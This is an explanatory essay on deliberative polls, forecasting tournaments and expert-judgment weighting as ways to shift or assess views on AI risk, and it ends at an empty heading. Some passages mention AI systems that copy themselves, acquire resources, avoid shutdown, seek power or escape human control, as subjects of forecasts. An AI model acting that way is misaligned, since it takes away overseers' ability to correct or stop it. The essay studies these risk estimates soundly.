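The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's later polls follow the same format. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* covers an October 2024 forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The forum had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. In October 2025, the lab asked Americans about Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*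 lists 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses, but became more open to these if users had safeguards such as approving an action before it is final. That announcement mentions no control group. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, summarises the same findings without before-and-after figures. Both pages are therefore better evidence of what participants thought than of whether the forum changed their minds. The lab has also announced a 2026 forum with more companies, and its *AI Wearables* describes another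 Meta forum, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians.

### Reading, talking or expecting to talk

A control group that only answers surveys can show that a deliberative poll changed people's views, but not which part of the poll changed them, because participants have read a briefing, heard experts, talked to strangers and known for weeks that they would have to discuss the subject.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that reading alone does little to change opinions. They cite two studies, by Farrar and colleagues (2010) and Sandefur and colleagues (2020), that separated information from the rest of a deliberative poll. People who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. These results support holding a discussion, but the information may still matter, since people may need to discuss a briefing before it affects them.

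Expecting a discussion could also change people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found in 1990 that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements or have them evaluated. Someone who expects to explain her view of AI regulation at a meeting may read both sides beforehand and change her mind before she meets anyone.

Participants in a deliberative poll may change their minds because of experiences outside the discussion. In the 2023 Meta forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and Chang and colleagues say that many people tried a chatbot after receiving their invitation. Over the same period, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Some may have changed their minds because they found a chatbot useful rather than because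 of other participants' arguments.

Organisers can separate these causes by randomly assigning people to four groups. The first only answers the surveys, the second also gets the briefing, the third gets the briefing and expects a discussion, and the fourth gets the briefing and has the discussion. The third group answers its second survey just before its discussion begins. If average support for a proposal rises by 0, 1, 4 and 6 points out of 100 respectively, reading accounts for one point, expecting to talk for three, and the discussion for two. The organisers could then get most of the effect by telling people to prepare for a discussion, but this would be honest only if they intended to hold one.

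Gastil (2018) writes in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that researchers have no integrated theory of precisely what benefits more deliberation would bring. Without one, organisers will find it hard to predict which parts of the method they can safely drop.

### Slanted briefings, company sponsors and missing people

The people who write the briefing choose many of the arguments that participants hear. In America in One Room, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on all five of the most divisive immigration proposals. A critic could suspect that the materials or experts favoured that side. Fishkin and colleagues reply that experts with opposing views checked the materials, and that several progressive economic proposals lost support among Democrats. This makes a general liberal slant unlikely, although the immigration briefing could still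 have leaned left and the economic briefing right. Organisers could test this by having each side write its own briefing and giving every participant both, in random order.

Moderators can steer a discussion through the questions they ask or the people they call on. In Dallas, the organisers trained moderators to hide their own views, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This is stronger evidence against obvious pressure than against subtle pressure, which participants might not notice. In the 2023 Meta forum, software managed the speaking queue, nudged quiet people to talk and intervened when anyone was uncivil. The software applied the same rules to every group, but any flaw in those rules would affect all the groups.

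Sponsorship is another concern. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the results could affect its products. Participants who knew Meta was behind the forum may have wanted to be agreeable, and more of them had a positive view of AI afterwards than before. However, they also turned against the secret use of personal data, which Meta is unlikely to have wanted. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for the 2025 industry forum. Such checks can make the questions fairer, but a sponsor that helps set the agenda still influences which opinions the poll can measure. The 2023 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, so the forum couldn't show whether participants wanted companies to build more powerful ones.

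Fishkin has co-written much of the research on the effects of deliberative polling. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes the method as "invented, and more or less owned and operated" by him, so he has an interest in the result. Control groups and published data reduce this problem because other researchers can repeat the analysis, as Goyal and colleagues did in part for the 2023 forum.

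The loss of participants may be the most serious objection to the 2023 results. Interviewers surveyed more than 16,000 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control groups. Choosing controls who had also wanted to come strengthened the design. But only 39% of those invited were in the final sample, compared with 74% of the controls, so the two groups could easily have become different.

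Chang and colleagues reply that participants and controls had similar views before the forum. The data support this well in three countries, where the two groups' first answers differed significantly on one to three of the 36 proposals, about as many as expected by chance. The support is weaker in Germany, where they differed significantly on 13.

People who attend a meeting may differ from those who stay at home, but organisers can largely correct for this by surveying everyone they invited. After the 2023 forum, the organisers sent the second survey only to participants and controls. Suppose they had surveyed all invitees, 40% of whom attended, and the invitees' average answer was 0.24 points above the control group's. If the invitation had no effect on people who stayed at home, the meeting raised attendees' answers by an average of 0.24/0.4, or 0.6 points. This estimate is valid even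 if attendees were unusually curious or agreeable, as long as people were randomly assigned to the invited and control groups and most of them answered the second survey.

### What carries over to experts?

Some of the apparent persuasion in a deliberative poll comes from people forming an opinion for the first time. Among Germans in the 2023 forum, support for predictable answers from chatbots that provide information rose by 11.8 percentage points, while the share who answered "don't know" fell by 11.4 points. Few AI researchers lack an opinion about AI risk, so a meeting of experts should produce less of this kind of change.

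America in One Room gives some reason to expect that experts could change their minds. Participants with the strongest views changed them considerably, and Fishkin and colleagues suspect that many had never seriously engaged with the other side. The same could be true of some AI experts, who may know the technical literature well but have encountered the opposing case only in hostile summaries. Experts who have debated their opponents for years would hear fewer new arguments.

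Public positions are a larger obstacle, because experts who have defended a view in print may stick to it. Confidential surveys and the absence of a vote help, and organizers of an expert meeting could easily copy both, as well as the practice of having opponents check the briefing. The sessions with competing experts need more adaptation. Participants could question specialists in fields other than their own, such as a virologist or someone who has run a chip factory.

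Random sampling is much harder with experts on AI risk, because nobody has a complete list of them and any definition of expertise will leave out people whom one side considers essential. Organisers could draw names at random from a list such as authors at major machine-learning conferences, but that list would include many people who have never thought much about catastrophic risk.

Expert meetings also tend to be small. The American sample in the 2023 forum had about 630 people, and shifts of less than half a point on the 0–10 scale were mostly not significant. If a meeting had 20 experts and a control group of 20, and their answers varied as much, a shift would generally need to be almost two points to be significant. A meeting that changed experts' views as much as the forum changed most opinions would therefore probably appear to have no effect.

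### Preferences and probabilities

Deliberative polls mostly ask what people want, while many disputes about AI risk are about what will happen. A person's support for a policy depends on both. Suppose a participant supports pausing AI development if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe without a pause, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of pausing. She puts L at 100 and C at 10, and she thinks p is 5%. The expected loss is 5, so she opposes a pause. If a discussion raises her p to 15%, she will support one. She will also support one if she still thinks p is 5% but decides that a pause would cost only 4, perhaps because she now cares less about getting new products quickly. A survey of support for the pause would record the same change in both cases.

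The 2023 forum did ask some factual questions. Participants in Germany, Spain and the US improved on all five knowledge questions about chatbots, and the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. In Brazil, that share rose by seven points, while correct answers to another question fell slightly. The answers were in the briefing materials, so the gains show that participants learned settled facts, but they are weak evidence of how participants would handle a question on which experts disagree.

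Other statements were closer to forecasts, in that nobody could look up the answer. The share of Brazilian participants who agreed that AI chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically fell from 59.9% to 52.8%. Participants reported whether they agreed rather than giving a probability, so the survey would have missed a change from "almost certain" to "slightly more likely than not" among those who agreed both times.

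Preferences and probabilities also need to be judged by different standards. Fishkin and colleagues present deliberative polling as a way to clarify the "will of the people", so they can value participants' final answers for having been reached under good conditions. The same conditions might make estimates of AI risk better considered, but those estimates could still be wrong. Organisers of expert meetings can borrow the method's format, but they should ask for probabilities and policy preferences separately. If support for a pause rises while estimates of the risk stay the same, participants probably changed their minds about the policy's benefits or drawbacks.

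## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk debated it?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with very different estimates of the risk from AI, had them argue for weeks, and asked them for probabilities along the way. Both times, the two sides were still far apart at the end.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The first attempt, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, along with dozens of nearer-term developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams's account reverses those numbers. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks.

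Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and commented on each other's reasoning. The institute offered both sides bonuses for persuasive explanations. The table gives median estimates for events before 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
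| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The percentage scale may have inflated these figures, as it apparently did in the survey of college graduates, but both groups used the same scale and still differed by a factor of eight on extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. This is some evidence against inattention as the reason views didn't change, although the most active participants may also have been the most committed to their views.

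Attrition makes the result harder to interpret. A reader of the institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If that is right, the experts' final median covers only about half of them. If the least worried experts left because they found the exercise pointless, the median would rise without anyone becoming more worried, which could hide a real move towards the superforecasters. It is equally possible that the most worried experts left, which would lower the median without anyone becoming less worried.

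The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity. The XPT therefore can't show how AI researchers in general would have responded to four months of argument.

The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. The two groups have also been about equally accurate so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If both groups expect much the same things by 2030, events up to then will do little to show which of them is right about 2100. The institute had written the XPT's questions itself, so for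 its next study it asked the participants to find better ones.

### Eight weeks of arguing one to one

Several readers of the XPT results thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, wasn't enough to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped in 2022.

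The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 was partly a response to such complaints. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, whom the organisers expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

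The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not have counted if the survivors rebuilt.

Before the project, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century could be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where the moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. The median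 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

### How far the estimates moved

| Estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the direction of their net change depends on which average is used. Although these shifts were small, a fair number of participants changed their estimates. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and one changed a number only to correct a typing error. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

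The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.81 to 5.34. Saying that a fifth of the disagreement disappeared would be technically correct but rather misleading, because a fall from 25% to 20% looks large in percentage points but requires little evidence.

Much of the narrowing also had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave this change in attitudes as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research had begun to seem more feasible, and mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. This was presumably the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which came out the day before the project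 ended.

Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. So at most three people changed their minds because of the discussions. There was no control group of equally worried people who followed the same news but skipped the debate, so the only evidence for why participants changed their minds is their own explanations, and people don't always know their own reasons.

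Some convergence should also have appeared by chance, because the organisers chose people for their extreme views. If a person's answers a couple of months apart have a correlation of 0.92 when nothing has happened in between, regression to the mean would shrink the log-odds gap by 8%, which is as much as it actually shrank. The effect was probably weaker in this study, because the organisers selected the sceptics by their answers in 2022 and the concerned participants largely by reputation, so some of the drift had probably happened before the first survey of 2023. Nearly equal numbers of sceptics also moved up and down, with little sign of a shift towards the middle. But the news and regression both pushed the concerned group's estimates down, so persuasion in the debate can explain little of the convergence.

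### What a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants what would change their minds. They define a crux as a question whose answer will be known, usually by 2030, and should shift a person's estimate for 2100. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent around ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions.

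Take a concerned participant who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it does, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to average out to her present belief, since she should already have made any change she could predict:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

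To put a value on the crux, we need a measure of her uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which is zero when she is sure of the answer and highest when she is at 50%:

uncertainty = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Situation | Chance | Her estimate | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 25% | 0.562 |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.232 |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.608 |

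Her average uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or 0.533. Learning the crux therefore removes an average of 0.029 of her original 0.562, or about 5%, while learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. If nothing happens, which is the most likely case, her uncertainty rises slightly, to 0.608.

Rosenberg and colleagues took the most valuable crux for each participant and found that its median value was 5.3% of an oracle's for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. A sceptic who put the risk at 1% would get about 9.5% from an event with a 20% chance of happening that would raise her estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't.

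Some popular topics of debate had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Many participants didn't think 4% growth would be very surprising or have much to do with catastrophe. Concerned participants did care about whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070, but that question may take until 2070 to settle, so it is of little use to anyone organising a meeting now.

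An alarming event can also have little value as a crux if people think it is very unlikely. If AI systems killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happened.

### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

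A crux that matters to one person may do nothing to reduce their disagreement with someone else. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the ideal crux for reducing disagreement with two invented people, Alice and Bob, who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and their disagreement about extinction will almost disappear.

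The real participants were nothing like Alice and Bob. One of the best cruxes was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These were the median answers:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
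|---|---|---|
| Chance of this finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The groups disagreed about how likely the finding was, but they would remain more than 20 percentage points apart whatever METR found. Even a discovery that multiplied the sceptics' estimate by ten would raise it only to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for the median pair of opponents, learning what METR found would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

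Sceptics can't consistently expect their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement between two people, they would probably disagree less already.

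The groups were also uncertain about different things, so evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. Concerned participants wanted to know whether researchers would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics, many of whom thought that killing everyone would be very hard, were more interested in whether new lethal technologies would emerge and whether AI systems would try to gain power.

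Participants may have pictured different events when answering the same question. Someone who fears AI might take "an AI resists being shut down" to mean a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory demonstration that only technically meets the definition. Both could then answer honestly and still make the question look like a poor crux.

The 5% figure is rough. Most of the forecasts took ten minutes, and the researchers asked participants only for their estimate if the event happened, then calculated what it would be if the event didn't happen. They also considered each crux separately. Several surprising events together might close much more of the gap, but nobody made forecasts for combinations of events.

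### Was the format to blame?

In the comments under the XPT announcement, former participants complained about how the tournament worked. One said they spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They had about a dozen teammates, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant said they had changed their mind in many good conversations but couldn't recall doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

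The 2023 study fixed several of these problems with video calls, moderators, pay for up to ten hours a week and a single main subject. Participants seem to have understood each other. In a closing survey, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong in sequence, and that they distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. Sceptics knew that their opponents pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless.

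Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, which seems fair. If shallow discussion had been the main obstacle, a much deeper one should have produced a larger change than the one from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a shallow or a deep debate, and the second study recruited people with more extreme views, who may be harder to persuade. Someone can also recite an argument without grasping why it persuades others.

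Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Some people on each side said the other side had misunderstood them or got the facts wrong. The institute has suggested that more time together in person might help. This is possible, but the median sceptic had already spent 80 hours working on the subject, far more than a two-day workshop would take.

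### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation of the XPT result. They argue that the lack of change in participants' beliefs would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners who weighed every clue about the distant future. An ideal reasoner treats a well-informed opponent's considered opinion as evidence, so it should shift her view at least a little, whatever she thinks of the arguments. The result is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. Forecasters who are badly wrong about 2100 will probably never find out, as they soon would with a forecast about next year.

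The forecasts fit this account. The strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

However, honest beliefs about AI could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects AI systems to improve steadily and escape human control around 2045 would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The strongest proponents may have overestimated other people's worries by assuming others thought as they did. These findings are also about the most worried people, so they provide less evidence about why the superforecasters didn't change their views.

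A more direct test would be to give both sides the same new study, with mixed results, and ask them to rate the strength of each part. If each side gave higher ratings to the parts that supported its view, confirmation seeking would be a better explanation than it is now. Participants could also write down beforehand what result would change their minds, which would make it harder to explain that result away later.

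### Different worldviews or different friends?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that arguments about AI often led back to more general assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. This group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

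In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A disagreement purely about AI wouldn't produce this correlation, so the disagreement seems to have a broader source, which could be a worldview or membership of a community that worries about all three.

The sceptics shared some of the concerned group's expectations about AI. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The groups differed most on timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping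 the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

When the researchers asked about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, the groups gave fairly close estimates of 30% and 40%. This was not convergence, because nobody had changed their views. Still, an organiser who had asked only about 2100 would have concluded that the sceptics saw almost no danger in AI, when several of them called a 1% risk alarmingly high.

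Worldviews are a problematic explanation because they can account for almost any failure to agree. To test the explanation, organisers could measure before the debate how much people trust long theoretical arguments on subjects unrelated to AI, then see whether that trust predicts who changes their mind. The institute lists a similar question among its ideas for future research.

Peers seem to matter too. For each group, the most valuable crux before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

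| Crux | Group | Median estimate if it happens | Median estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 6% | 32% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 1% | 0.02% |

Both groups gave much less weight to the other side's authorities than to their own. The median sceptic gave no weight to news that alignment researchers had changed their minds. The median concerned participant gave some weight to a change among superforecasters, but less than a fifth as much as to a change among alignment researchers.

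This can be reasonable, even if it looks like loyalty. If a colleague whose judgement you trust becomes far more worried, she has probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this informational influence is a likelier explanation than normative influence, but acknowledge that they can't separate the two. One way to separate them would be to show participants a respected peer's reasons for changing her mind. Participants who found the reasons weak but still moved toward her view would be following the person rather than the evidence, although they might suspect that she knew more than she had written down.

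Whichever it is, the finding helps explain why paying people to persuade their opponents achieved so little. Many of the arguments came from people whose opinions the listeners didn't regard as strong evidence.

### How often scientists change their minds

Adversarial collaborations in other fields suggest that the AI participants weren't unusually stubborn. About a third of the scientists Isch and colleagues questioned said they or their adversary had updated their beliefs. Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants in the AI study ended with a different estimate, but far fewer attributed the change to anything they had heard during the project.

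The two figures measure different things. The scientists reported from memory whether beliefs had changed, while the AI participants gave numbers that could show even a tiny change. Only 29 of the 87 people Isch and colleagues contacted took part, so their answers may not be typical.

The scientists' answers also tended to favour their own side. When they reported a change, they said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the adversary had moved towards them. Five complained that the adversary hadn't moved far enough. None thought the results had favoured the other side more. An arbiter who had mediated several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified it.

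Scientists can run experiments to help settle a disagreement, which gives them a big advantage over people debating AI risk. Most of the collaborations that Isch and colleagues studied produced new data that both sides had agreed in advance would be informative. The AI participants could agree on what to look for by 2030, but they had to finish their project in 2023 with little more than each other's arguments. A fairer comparison may be possible when their cruxes resolve.

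### Where estimates stood in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about major risks in LEAP, its repeated survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the following expert medians for an AI-related catastrophe on the same scale as in the XPT, where over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Each estimate assumes a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030.

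| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even LEAP's estimate for rapid progress is a little below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2100. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP has a different panel and its questions, unlike the XPT's, specify a pace of progress. The 2023 adversarial collaboration is even harder to compare, because its definition of an existential catastrophe excluded most events that would kill 10% of humanity.

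Experts and superforecasters gave much closer forecasts for a smaller disaster. LEAP participants estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The published highlights don't give superforecasters' medians for the larger catastrophe, so we can't tell from them whether the gap found in the XPT has narrowed.

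LEAP's two scenarios work rather like a crux. If an expert gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, with nothing in between, the panel's medians for 2100 would put her overall estimate at 4%. Learning which scenario came true would remove about 8% of her uncertainty, more than the median concerned participant's best crux in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many individual capabilities made little difference to either camp, but the rapid scenario combines many of them, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

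## How can one tell whether a change was an improvement?

Suppose the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had all ended at 5%. Their agreement would have been remarkable, but their estimates would not necessarily have been better. If the best estimate from all the available evidence was 0.2%, the concerned group's estimates would have improved and the sceptics' would have got much worse. If it was 20%, the reverse would be true.

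Nobody can check an estimate for 2100 yet, so organisers need indirect evidence. They can score participants on other questions with known answers, or test whether participants' beliefs change in the way a rational person's would.

### Testing the experts

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method of structured expert judgment. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about, as well as calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. At a meeting on AI risk, a calibration question might be "What share of US companies will report using AI in the next official survey?"

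For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If her percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins, and 5% in the highest. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that the model gives each expert two scores and turns them into a weight. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would do at least this badly through bad luck:

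calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how surprising the mismatch between sᵢ and pᵢ is.

An expert could get a high calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question:

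information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of the plausible range that bin i covers. The organisers average this score over all the questions and multiply it by the calibration score. The result sets the expert's weight, unless her calibration score falls below a cutoff, in which case she gets no weight.

The table gives an invented example with 20 questions, a scale from 0 to 100 and a cutoff of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins.

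| Expert | Typical percentiles | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 43% |
| Tom | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 57% |
| Lena | 45, 50, 55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0% |

Half the true answers fell outside Lena's ranges, when only a tenth should have, so she gets no weight. Tom gets the most weight. His ranges missed more often than Maria's, but they were a third as wide, and his misses could easily have been bad luck.

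Suppose Maria, Tom and Lena put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10% and 60%. The simple average is 25%, and the weighted average is about 8%. If Lena lowers her estimate to 15% during a meeting, the simple average falls to 10% but the weighted average doesn't change. The organisers could then report that the group had moved towards the view of the members who did best on the test questions. This is better evidence of improvement than convergence alone, although Lena's overconfidence on those questions doesn't prove that 60% was wrong.

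### The dispute over performance weights

Experts' scores on such tests vary widely. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. It is less clear whether giving the best experts more weight leads to better answers than weighting all experts equally.

Performance weights are almost certain to look good on the questions used to calculate them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights on those questions in 32 of the 33 studies. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the calibration questions and score the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights did better on that test in 26 of the 33 studies.

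*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. It used 80% of the questions to set the weights, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. On average, performance weights scored 1.63 times as high on calibration multiplied by information. But equal weights had the better average calibration score, at 0.54 against 0.43. The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges, which may matter less to an official who mainly wants to avoid false confidence.

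Critics doubt that a short test can identify the best experts. For example, in a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the weights depended heavily on which 13 questions the researchers used to set them. Eight experts got some weight under at least one choice of questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general rather than any particular set of weights.

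The main reply to the critics is a shuffling test. For each question, the test randomly reassigns a panel's answers among its members, creating imaginary experts with a mixture of everyone's answers. If experts differed only through luck or tiredness, real panels should look much like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, however, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of 1,000 shuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at expressing uncertainty, at least over one set of questions. It doesn't show that the same people are better at judging the risk of extinction.

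Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research supporting it, but the data are public, so critics can run their own tests.

Even organisers who don't want to weight experts can use one of the findings. Cooke and colleagues compared the usual practice of averaging experts' best guesses (their medians) with averaging their whole distributions and taking the median of the result. The usual practice produced errors 1.46 times as large. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200.

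Averaging experts' percentiles can also misrepresent their views. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both original ranges plausible.

Researchers have used the classical model to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on Montserrat, while studies of AI risk have relied more on Delphi panels and tournaments. Cooke and colleagues distinguish sharply between structured expert judgment and expert surveys, and they discourage sending questionnaires to many experts in the hope that enough will reply. But their own method takes a lot of work. In the ice-sheet study, the team spent more time agreeing on calibration questions than writing them. Good calibration questions about AI would also go out of date quickly.

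### Accuracy before and after discussion

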